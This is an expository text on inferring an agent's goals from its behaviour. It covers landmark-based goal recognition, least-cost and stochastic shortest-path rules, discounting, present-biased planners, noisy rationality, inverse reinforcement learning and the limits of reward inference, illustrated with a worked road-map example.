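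In their example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D. The agent has then achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of the 10 for BED and 5 of the 11 for SAD, so the method chooses RED. But the two moves fit RED and BED equally well, since both words need E on top of D. RED is ahead only because the starting arrangement already satisfied more of its landmarks.

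Pereira and colleagues prove that if the observer sees every action and no candidate goal is part of another, the true goal always gets the highest score, although it may tie. The second condition matters on the road map. If the candidates are B and G, a driver who has just reached B has achieved all the landmarks for B but not all those for G, so the method will choose B until she drives on.

An observer who misses some actions can use the order of the landmarks to fill some of the gaps. Someone we first see on the bridge must already have been at A or C. But a few observations often don't provide enough evidence to identify the goal. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested the landmark method in four domains, with about 14 candidate goals per problem on average. They gave the same problems to several language models, including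 GPT-OSS, a small model from OpenAI. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among the goals with the top score.

| Actions seen | Landmark method: correct | Landmark method: goals named | GPT-OSS: correct | GPT-OSS: goals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 1.3 | 67% | 4.9 |
| 30% | 59% | 1.2 | 69% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 69% | 1.1 | 77% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 87% | 1.1 | 86% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.2 | 97% | 1.3 |

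GPT-OSS was right more often when it saw few actions, but it also named several goals at once.

Finding more landmarks does not necessarily help us identify the goal. *The More the Merrier?!* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) compared five ways of finding them. With a tenth of the actions visible, an exhaustive search that found 37 landmarks on average led to the right goal in 63 per cent of problems, while a method that found 21 did so in 67 per cent. One reason is that different goals can share landmarks. "At B" is a landmark for trips from S to D, to E and to G, so seeing a driver on the bridge does not help us choose between those three goals.

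### Landmarks as subgoals

Planning programs use landmarks mainly to break a long search into shorter ones. Suppose there are three possible actions at each step and the goal is twelve steps away. A program that tries everything must consider about 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. If there is a landmark every three steps, counting the goal as the last one, the program can search for each in turn and consider only about 4 × 3³ = 108 sequences.

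A program that takes the quickest route to each landmark may arrive unable to continue, like a driver who reaches a bridge with an empty tank. Chan and colleagues therefore built a program that weighs progress towards the next landmark against progress towards the final goal. They tested it on problems where actions have uncertain results, against a standard method that chooses actions by simulating many possible continuations. Their program did significantly better in five of the six domains, but the best balance between the next landmark and the final goal differed from problem to problem.

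## What a least-cost rule adds and what it leaves open

The landmarks on the road map do not determine whether the driver will go by A or by C. To predict this, researchers usually add the least-cost rule, which requires a number for every action and assumes that the driver takes a plan with the lowest total. LaValle (2020), in *Discrete Optimal Planning*, compares the running total to a taxi meter. On the road map, the total is measured in minutes.

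### Working back from the goal

The *cost-to-go* of a place is the lowest total cost at which the driver can get from there to the goal. Let J(x) be the cost-to-go of place x, c(x, a) the cost of taking action a there, and x′ the place to which a leads. Then J(G) = 0, and for every other place:

J(x) = minₐ [c(x, a) + J(x′)]

In words, the cost-to-go from a place is the smallest possible sum of the next step's cost and the cost-to-go from the place that step leads to. The equation holds because costs add up, so whichever step the driver takes first, following the least-cost plan from the next place keeps the total as low as possible.

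In *Backward value iteration* (2020), LaValle solves such equations by starting at the goal and working back. On the map this takes a few lines:

| Place | Calculation | Minutes to G | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 + 0 | 3 | G |
| E | 3 + 0 | 3 | G |
| B | 1 + 3, by D or by E | 4 | D or E |
| A | 2 + 4 | 6 | B |
| C | 2 + 4 | 6 | B |
| S | 2 + 6 = 8 by A, 3 + 6 = 9 by C | 8 | A |

The table leaves out roads that lead back towards S, because a driver who takes one has to make up the lost ground later.

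For a driver at S, the rule excludes C. It also gives a policy, so if a wrong turning takes the driver to C, the rule predicts B next.

At B the rule cannot choose between D and E, because they are equally good. Theorists who need a single answer stipulate one. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, for example, assume that an agent always settles ties in the same way, such as by going to whichever place comes first in a fixed list. Real ties are also hard to identify. If a traffic light at D adds ten seconds on average, the rule predicts E as firmly as it predicts A over C, but an observer who measures in whole minutes will still see a tie.

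### How much depends on the costs

Suppose the road from S to A has a toll that the driver dislikes as much as losing 2 minutes. That road now costs 4, so the routes through A cost 10, while the routes through C still cost 9. The rule now predicts C instead of A. Any toll worth more than 1 minute to the driver has this effect, because the routes through A were only 1 minute faster.

An observer can look up the toll, but its value in minutes depends on the driver. If the toll is 1 euro, the rule predicts that a driver who would pay 2 euros to save a minute will go by A, and that one who would pay only 50 cents will go by C. Probabilistic versions of the rule make higher-cost routes less likely instead of excluding them, so their predictions change more gradually with the value a driver puts on a minute.

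Adding a ferry from S to D changes the prediction if the crossing takes less than 5 minutes. If it takes 3 minutes, S–D–G takes 6, and the driver will avoid A, B and C. The tie between D and E also disappears. If the crossing takes 9 minutes, S–D–G takes 12, and the rule still predicts A. The driver will still cross the bridge at B, though they no longer have to.

In all these cases the driver wants to be at G and follows the least-cost rule. The predictions differ because the costs differ, and the goal "be at G" does not supply any costs.

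No choice of costs is neutral, either. LaValle points out that if every action costs 1, the least-cost plans are those with the fewest steps. All four direct routes on the map use four roads, so this choice allows C again. If every action costs 0, all plans that reach the goal have the same cost, including the trip with the forgotten wallet.

An observer who knows only that every road has a positive cost cannot exclude any of the four direct routes in advance. Any one of them would have the lowest total cost if each of its roads had a cost of 1 and every other road had a cost of 100. The observer can exclude routes that visit the same place twice, because cutting out the loop always lowers the total cost. Positive costs therefore make the separate ban on loops that some researchers add unnecessary.

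Adding up the costs is itself an assumption. A robot moving through a cluttered building may get stuck in one narrow gap, however short the rest of its route is. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, therefore score a route by its highest-cost step. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to pass through one of two gateways, which cost 90 and 30, while every other cell cost 20. It chose the gateway that cost 30 and would have done so even if the detour had been long. On the road map, the longest road on each of the four direct routes takes 3 minutes, so all four tie under this score.

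*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) ranks strategies by how many disturbances it takes to make them fail. In its example, a drone can reach its target by flying close to some trees, where a gust of wind may push it into them, or by staying farther from them. To predict which path the drone takes, someone who knew the target and the length of both paths would still need to know how much weight the drone's designers gave to wind.

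### When only arriving counts

Instead of choosing a cost function, we could assume that the driver only wants to maximize the probability of arriving. Let P(x) be the highest probability of ever reaching G that any policy achieves from x. A driver can get to G from anywhere on the map, so P is 1 everywhere.

Turning back then scores as well as going on. A driver at D can take the road to G or return to B, where P is also 1. A driver who goes back and forth between B and D forever always chooses a top-scoring action but never arrives, because the score measures only whether the driver could still get to G. Some chess programs make aimless moves in won positions for much the same reason.

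This cannot happen when the driver minimizes driving time. Each step of a fastest plan reduces the minimum remaining driving time by the time that step takes, from 8 to 6, 4, 3 and finally 0, so the driver arrives after four steps.

Zhang and colleagues found endless loops with their most-expensive-step score as well. A driver who reaches B through A has driven no road longer than 2 minutes, but the last road to G takes 3. The driver can keep the score at 2 indefinitely by going back and forth between A and B. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by making total time matter too. They set a deadline, 200 steps in their test, and impose a huge penalty for missing it.

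### Dead ends and the price of failure

Where actions have uncertain results, the agent cannot know in advance what a policy will cost. The least-cost rule then uses the *expected* cost, which is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If T(x, a, x′) is the probability that action a leads from x to x′, the equation becomes:

J(x) = minₐ [c(x, a) + Σ T(x, a, x′) J(x′)]

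The sum runs over every state the action may lead to. Researchers call this the *stochastic shortest-path problem*. They usually assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, and that any policy that may never reach it has an infinite expected cost.

Many real problems have *dead ends*, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every way of climbing carries some risk of death. If we count death as an infinite cost, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so a careful climb ranks no better than a reckless one under the least-cost rule.

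Kolobov and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage criterion. The agent first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal. It then chooses one of these with the lowest expected cost, counting only the attempts that succeed. On the road map, the goal can be reached with probability 1 from every place, so the agent first discards policies that circle for ever and then chooses an 8-minute route.

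Some failures are less serious than death. In another of their examples, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get there in time, while a much cheaper airline ticket involves a connection the traveller may miss. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the airline. Here the agent assigns failure a finite penalty and gives up whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least as high as that penalty.

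How the agent behaves can depend entirely on this price. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between a risky action, which costs 1 and has an even chance of ending at the goal or in a dead end, and a safe action, which costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If failure costs D, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + D/2. This gives three ranges:

| Price of failure | What the agent does |
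|---|---|
| Below 2 | Gives up at once |
| Between 2 and 4 | Takes the risky action |
| Above 4 | Takes the safe action |

When the penalty for failure is exactly 4, the risky action, which fails half the time, ties with the safe one. An observer who knows the goal, the probabilities and the cost of each action still cannot predict the choice without knowing how bad the agent thinks failure is. Kolobov and colleagues prove that any finite penalty above some threshold gives the same policies as the two-stage criterion. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but a penalty of 500 was high enough in all their test problems.

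The two-stage criterion can make an agent excessively cautious. In the example above, the agent would take the safe action even if it cost 3 million, and even if the risky action failed only once in a billion attempts. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) instead lets the designer set a maximum acceptable probability of failure and minimizes the cost within that limit.

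The best policy may then involve choosing at random. Suppose the agent tolerates a 10 per cent chance of failure and counts the costs of failed attempts too. Always taking the risky action would fail too often, and always taking the safe one would cost 3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.2, it fails exactly 10 per cent of the time and its average cost is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. Even someone who knows everything about this agent can then give only probabilities for its next action.

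The goal also does not settle whether to count failed attempts, and Otsubo treats both versions. For example, two policies might each succeed nine times in ten. The first costs 5 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second costs 6 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. An agent that counts only successes prefers the first, but one that counts every attempt prefers the second, because its average cost is 5.5 rather than 14.5.

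### Discounting as a hidden time cost

Designers of artificial agents often give a reward only for reaching the goal, but *discount* it, multiplying its value by a fixed factor for each unit of time before the agent arrives. With a discount of 0.9 per minute and a reward of 1, arriving after t minutes is worth 0.9ᵗ. On the road map, an 8-minute route is worth 0.430 and a 9-minute route 0.387, so the driver takes the 8-minute route through A. The discount makes faster routes worth more, even though the reward is only for arriving.

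*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) notes that discounted problems are special cases of stochastic shortest-path problems. Replacing the discount with a risk, as Otsubo does in part of his method, shows the connection. A driver with a discount of 0.9 per minute makes the same choices as one who cares only about arriving but whose car has a 10 per cent chance each minute of breaking down for good.

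When travel times are certain, discounting and minimizing time lead to the same routes. When they are uncertain, the two can disagree. Compare a road that always takes 10 minutes with one that has an even chance of taking 5 or 17:

| Road | Average time | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 10 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 |
| 5 or 17 minutes | 11 | (0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁷) / 2 = 0.379 |

A driver who minimizes expected time takes the reliable road, while a driver who discounts takes the other road, although it is a minute slower on average. The discounting driver chooses it because each extra minute takes away less value than the one before. Compared with taking the reliable road, arriving 5 minutes earlier adds 0.242 in value, while arriving 7 minutes later subtracts only 0.182.

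Discounting also makes an agent trade safety for speed. A 5-minute road that leads to a dead end 30 per cent of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.590 = 0.413, which is more than the reliable road. An agent following the two-stage criterion would never take the 5-minute road.

People do not seem to choose this way, at least when the prize is money. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies choices in which the prize is fixed but the payment date is random. Anyone who maximizes expected discounted value should prefer a random date to a certain date equal to its average. In an experiment with real incentives, almost all the subjects violated this prediction. A discount that works well for training a program may therefore predict a person's choices poorly.

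### Agents that depart from their own plans

The shortest-path equation implies that if S–A–B–D–G is a least-cost plan at S, then B–D–G is still a least-cost plan when the driver gets to B. Someone who knows the plan at the start can therefore predict the whole trip, apart from ties. Discounting by the same factor every minute preserves this consistency, because as time passes it changes the values of all the remaining options in the same proportion. The consistency fails if the agent gives extra weight to whatever it has to do *now*.

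Kleinberg and Oren model such an agent. At each point it counts the cost of the next step in full but multiplies all later costs by a number β below 1. It chooses the path with the lowest total, takes one step, and repeats the calculation from there. It does not foresee that a later step's cost will count in full once that step comes next.

In their first example, the agent has to get from s to t with β = ½. There are three paths:

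| Path | True cost | Cost as seen from s |
|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 |
| s–c–d–t | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| s–c–e–t | 8 + 2 + 16 = 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 |

The agent sets out for c, planning to continue through d. At c, the step to d costs 8 in full and the rest counts as 4, for a total of 12. The step to e costs 2 and the rest counts as 8, for a total of 10. The agent therefore goes through e, and its actual total cost is 26, when it could have been 20.

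The agent does not follow s–c–d–t for any value of β. If β is above ⅔, it goes by a from the start. If β is below ⅔, it goes to c planning to follow s–c–d–t, then changes its mind. In that case, an observer who asked the agent for its plan at s and believed the answer would predict the wrong path. An observer who knew how the agent weighs costs, including its β, could predict the path exactly. Without β, the observer would still have only two paths to consider. Kleinberg and Oren prove that the number of different paths, over all values of β, is at most the number of links in the graph.

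The extra cost can be very large. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package until, months later, a friend offered to send it for him. Suppose that sending a package costs 1 today, that this cost grows by half each day, and that waiting costs nothing. With β = ½, sending it today counts as 1, and sending it tomorrow counts as half of 1.5, or 0.75, so the agent waits. The next day it faces the same choice with all the costs multiplied by 1.5, so it waits again. If the last chance comes after ten days, the agent sends the package then at a cost of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times the cost on the first day.

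In the graph of this story, each day links to the next day and to the state in which the agent has sent the package. A chain of k points that all link to one further point is called a *k-fan*. Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest possible cost grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a fan that includes at least a fixed share of its points. (A graph "contains" a fan if we can produce one by deleting points and links and merging neighbouring points.) Tang, Teng and colleagues later found the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014). If the graph contains no k-fan, the agent's cost is at most (1/β)ᵏ⁻² times the lowest possible cost. The graph with the three paths contains no 4-fan, so the total cost for an agent with β = ½ could never exceed four times the minimum, whatever the individual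 costs. In the example, its cost is 1.3 times the minimum.

These results apply only to graphs without loops. On a map with two-way roads, the agent may never arrive, even though it wants to reach the goal and dislikes every minute on the road. Suppose our driver has β = 0.4 and has reached D. The road to G counts as 3 minutes, but going back to B and finishing the trip from there counts as 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. So the driver returns to B, sets out again for D or E, turns back again, and never reaches G.

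Some people know that they put things off and plan accordingly. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study agents that correctly predict their own future choices. Suppose a report costs 1 to write on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and β is again ½. An agent that does not foresee its bias puts the report off on Thursday, expecting to write it on Friday, then puts it off again on Friday. An agent that foresees its bias knows on Thursday that if it waits, it will end up writing the report on Saturday. It compares 1 with half of 2.25, which is 1.125, and writes the report on Thursday. The two agents have the same goal, costs and bias, but act differently because only one foresees its own choices.

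Foresight does not always change the path. In the graph with three paths, an agent that knew it would go on from c to e would count the cost of that path as 17, still less than the 18 for going by a. Its actual cost would also be 26, but it would not depart from its plan. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the cost to an agent that correctly foresees its bias is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost. This bound does not hold for an agent that underestimates its bias, which can do as badly as one that does not foresee it at all.

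If the agent is free to give up, the bias can also make it stop halfway. Kleinberg and Oren describe a task with two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7 at the end. With β = ½, the agent sees a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so it begins. After the first step, it sees a cost of 4 and a reward of 3.5, so it stops. Someone who saw it start and predicted that it would finish would be wrong, even though the task and the reward stayed the same.

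Options that the agent never uses can also affect what the agent does. Removing a road that a consistent least-cost driver was not going to take doesn't change the route. But Kleinberg and Oren describe a student, again with β = ½, who has three weeks to complete two projects. A week with no project costs 1, a week with one costs 4, a week with both costs 9, and finishing the course brings a reward of 16. She first plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week she decides to leave both until the third, when she drops out because 9 is more than half of 16. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she completes the course.

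Leaving in options that the agent will not take can also help, because the prospect of an easier path later may keep it going. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies whether adding or deleting a few tasks can make an agent pass through particular steps on the way to its goal. Tang and colleagues prove that even finding a set of deletions that gets the agent to the goal is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every graph.

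## Predicting likely paths and inferring goals from behaviour

Under the least-cost rule, a driver who wants to save time never goes from S to G by way of C, because that takes 9 minutes instead of 8. Real drivers often make such trips because they misjudge a queue, follow a habit or don't care about a minute. Researchers who model people therefore often assume *noisy rationality*, under which better plans are more probable but worse ones still occur.

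### From costs to probabilities

The usual formula gives each plan a weight that shrinks exponentially as its cost rises, then divides by the sum of all the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(plan) = exp(−β × cost) / Σ exp(−β × cost)

The sum runs over all the available plans. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly cost affects the choice. With β = 1 per minute, each extra minute divides a route's probability by about 2.7. For the four direct routes on the map, this gives:

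| β | Each 8-minute route | Each 9-minute route | Share of trips through A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 95% |
| 10 | almost 0.5 | almost 0 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the driver ignores cost and chooses at random. As β grows, the predictions approach those of the least-cost rule, except that the formula also gives equal probability to options tied for least cost. This is a further assumption, since a driver might always turn off at D out of habit.

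Small changes in cost now have small effects on the prediction. Raising the toll on the S-to-A road from the equivalent of 0.9 minutes to 1.1 minutes reverses the least-cost prediction, but with β = 1 the predicted share of trips through A falls only from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent.

The formula's probabilities depend only on differences in travel time, so adding an hour to every route doesn't change them. Routes of 68 and 69 minutes get the same probabilities as routes of 8 and 9 minutes. An observer who thinks people care less about a minute on a long trip needs a smaller β for long trips.

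The observer must also decide which plans are available. The figures above cover only the direct routes. If we also include every plan with loops, such as going from B to D and back before driving on, the driver visits some place twice on about one trip in three at β = 1. When β is below about 0.52, the weights of the looping plans add up to infinity, so the formula gives no answer.

### Counting the same road twice

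If the street from S to A has two lanes and a modeller enters them as separate roads, the map has four 8-minute routes and two 9-minute routes. With β = 1, the predicted share of trips through A then rises from 73 to 84 per cent, even though the street and the travel times are the same.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily this happens when people or robots move through open space, where every path has countless near-copies. In its simplest example, one path goes left round an obstacle and an equally good one goes right, so each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the probability of going left to 0.25.

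Bobu and colleagues fix this by comparing paths on the features that make them good or bad, such as length. Paths with exactly the same features count as a single option, and its probability is divided equally among them. The two lanes then split one route's probability, and the share of trips through A returns to 73 per cent. When paths are only similar, the method divides each path's weight by a measure of how many other paths have features close to its own.

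They tested this on people who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In one group, which saw one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw two extra paths on the right. The standard formula predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the repaired one predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent did. This is good evidence against the standard formula but, with only 37 people in the second group, weaker evidence for the repaired one. Both formulas also failed to predict a slight preference for one of the three paths on the right.

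The repair requires a list of the features that matter to the traveller. If travel time is the only feature, an 8-minute ferry trip counts as the same option as an 8-minute trip over the bridge, even for a driver who gets seasick and would prefer the bridge.

### Running the model backwards

We can also use the same formula to infer goals from steps, which researchers call *inverse planning*. Suppose the driver may be going to C or G, and we see her take the road from S to C. If she is going to C, the direct road takes 3 minutes and the route through A and B takes 6, so with β = 1 she takes the direct road with probability 0.95. If she is going to G, she goes through C with probability 0.27. If both destinations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives C a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 78 per cent. If she goes to C on only one trip in ten, that probability falls to 28 per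 cent. The result depends on how likely we thought each destination was beforehand, as well as on the travel times and β.

An observer who knows the destinations can infer the costs instead. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much of a given reward as possible. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that too many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

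They treat the reward for a path as a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and require the model's average for each feature to match the average in the data. Many probability distributions meet this requirement. Suppose we know only that our driver's trips take 8.27 minutes on average. She might take S–A–B–D–G on 73 per cent of days and S–C–B–E–G on the rest. But nothing in the data suggests that she always goes through D after A and through E after C.

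Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as matching the averages requires. It follows the exponential formula, and for our driver it gives the row of the table with β = 1. To find the feature weights, their program starts from a guess, calculates the average features that the guess implies, and corrects the weights until the averages match. It avoids listing every path by working back from the destination, as in calculating the cost-to-go, but it sums the exponential weights of the alternatives instead of keeping only the one with the lowest cost. They fitted the model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

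Ziebart and colleagues also compare their model with one that applies the formula to each turn separately. In their example, there are three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. Their own model gives each path a probability of one third, while the turn-by-turn model gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each, with different probabilities for the return trip. They consider the unequal probabilities a defect because equally good paths should be equally probable. This is less clear in light of the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, where people did seem to treat similar paths partly as a group.

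The duplicate-option problem also affects inference. In another experiment by Bobu and colleagues, people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug away from a laptop. A program then inferred their preferences by comparing the path with a random sample of alternatives. With 100 alternatives or fewer, the program's conclusions varied more from sample to sample when it used the standard formula than when it used the repaired one. But when it pooled the paths of all twelve people, the standard formula gave more consistent results.

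### Recognising goals from two costs

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to infer goals without adding up the probabilities of many paths. For each candidate goal, an ordinary planning program calculates two numbers: the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the probability of the observations given that goal is:

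P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

For the driver who has set out for C, Δ is 9 − 8 = 1 if she wants to be at G and 3 − 6 = −3 if she wants to be at C. With β = 1 this gives 0.27 and 0.95, as before. The two methods agree here because each first road leads to the same number of equally quick routes. In general they differ, because this one ignores the number of plans. If four plans are equally quick and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of a half, though a quarter would be more accurate. However, counting both lanes to A doesn't change the probability that the driver goes to A.

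Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method accepted a goal only if an optimal plan for it fitted the observations. In their example, an agent wanders across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. It never follows a shortest path to any of them, so the earlier method rejects all six. Their newer method first favours three of the goals, then one of those three together with a fourth, and finally the right one.

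How well an observer infers a goal depends partly on how well it can plan. In one test, the agent was stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer used an exact planner, the right word was always among those ranked first, though six words on average tied for first when only a tenth of the actions were visible. A faster planner, which accepted the first plan it found, took under a minute instead of about 20 minutes or more. But it never ranked the right word first after seeing a tenth of the actions, and did so only 54 per cent of the time after seeing half.

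Reducing a whole path to two costs also discards information. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) describes an agent that sets off in one direction and then starts to loop round. The goal the agent is turning towards seems likely to a person looking at the whole path, but several cost-based formulas rank two other goals first because they compare the latest position with the plans available at the start. Duhamel and colleagues instead calculate how the remaining cost to each goal changes at every step, and train a neural network to set how much weight older steps get.

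All these calculations use the observer's map. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) notes that most recognition methods assume this model of the situation is complete and correct. If the observer doesn't know that the road to A is closed, a driver who heads for C on her way to G will look as if C is her goal.

### Agents that plan as they go

Noisy rationality describes an agent that knows how good every plan is but sometimes picks a worse one. People often err in a different way, by planning a few steps, acting, and only then discovering a problem. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this process. Its agent searches for a plan until it has examined a limited, randomly chosen number of states. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising state it found, and plans again when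 it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

In one test world, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. An agent that plans a short way ahead may walk to the first door with one key, find that it needs a second key, and go back. It may also use its only key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem and get permanently stuck. A method that considers only successful plans cannot explain an agent that gets stuck this way, although the agent's goal is fairly obvious to anyone watching.

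To infer the goal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the guesses and drops those that fit its moves badly. When the agent turns back for the second key, the program gives more weight to guesses in which the agent needed that key. A model that assumes noisy rationality can more easily treat the return as an accident. The program's inferences were also closer to those of eight people who watched the same agents, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rationality model.

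They compared how often each method ranked the true goal first when it had seen three-quarters of the actions:

| World | Possible goals | Limited planning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Stacking words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores in the fourth column are low mostly because that method needs a policy for the entire world, and in the larger worlds the program could not finish computing one. The "help" in the last column was to tell the program in advance which states the agent would visit. With it, noisy rationality did at least as well as limited planning in every world. The suboptimal agents in this test also planned exactly as the first method assumed. When five people controlled the agent instead, that method still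 found the right goal in 79 per cent of the maze problems and 73 per cent of the word problems.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

Each of these methods assumes something about how the agent plans and then infers what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it is impossible to learn both from behaviour without further assumptions.

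They split an agent into a reward, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Suppose we know exactly what our driver does at every place on the map, and that from S she always takes S–A–B–D–G. At least four descriptions fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To reach G quickly | Well |
| To reach G slowly | As badly as possible |
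| Nothing | She makes these turns whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these turns | She does whatever is rewarded at once |

Any reward fits any policy, because some planner always maps that reward to that policy. The "planner" in the third row ignores the reward and always returns the same policy.

Preferring the simplest description gives us little reason to reject the three that seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Any description that fits the policy can be used to compute it, so no description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The third and fourth descriptions consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are almost as short as a description can be. The second is only slightly longer than the first, since reversing both the reward and the planner takes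 very little code.

They also argue that a sensible description of a human being would be longer than the silly ones, because it would have to record every bias and its strength, for example why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples but don't prove it. Even if the sensible description were only as long as the others, simplicity would give us no reason to choose it.

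Despite this result, any of the four descriptions can be used to predict what the driver does on this map, because all four fit everything she does there. The first two also agree about new maps. If a quick ferry starts running, a driver who wants to be fast and plans well will take it, and so will one who wants to be slow and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The difference between these two matters to someone who wants to help the driver, because a helper who believed the second description would direct her to the slowest road.

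People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a program would also need some to infer human preferences.

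### When every behaviour has a goal

The fourth description in the table, in which the driver wants to make exactly the turns she makes, is a problem even if we assume she plans perfectly. Shah argued in a follow-up essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), that any behaviour is optimal for some goal about histories. One such goal gives a score of 1 to the history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. A driver who circles between B and D all night then achieves her goal perfectly. If we put no limit on goals, every route is consistent with her having a goal, so knowing that she has one doesn't help us predict which route she will take.

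In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah therefore excludes goals such as "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", though he admits he has no theory of where to draw the line. One natural place is between outcome goals and history goals. If the goal may concern only the driver's final position, and she follows the least-cost rule with positive costs, then many trips fit no goal. For example, she would never drive S–A–S–C–B–D–G, because wherever she wanted to end up, a lower-cost route would take her there.

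This reply works only if we also limit what counts as part of the final state. If the state includes a record of the route, a history goal can be restated as an outcome goal, such as "be at G with a record that reads S–A–S–C–B–D–G", and the problem returns. An observer who predicts with outcome goals therefore has to say which facts about the outcome an agent may care about, such as position, time and money.

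Changing the situation narrows the candidates further. A driver who goes through A every morning may want to save time or to pass the bakery there. If roadworks add 3 minutes to the road from S to A, a driver who wants to save time will switch to C, but one who wants to pass the bakery will not. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such tests resolve the ordinary ambiguity. If we already know that an agent acts optimally, we can infer its reward, apart from the units, from what it does in every possible arrangement of the world. But no number of such tests can show whether it acts optimally, because the driver who wants to be slow and always gets it wrong would also switch to C.

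### Measuring how much a goal helps

If a goal is worth attributing only when it helps to predict behaviour, we can try to measure how much it helps. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by quantifying Dennett's intentional stance. It considers noisily rational agents that pursue a candidate goal at every level of competence, and scores each agent by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual choices. The measure is the best agent's score minus the score for random guessing.

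Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of ½ and scores −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80 per cent and scores −0.50, so knowing about the cheese gains 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the gain is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If it goes each way half the time, the gain is zero.

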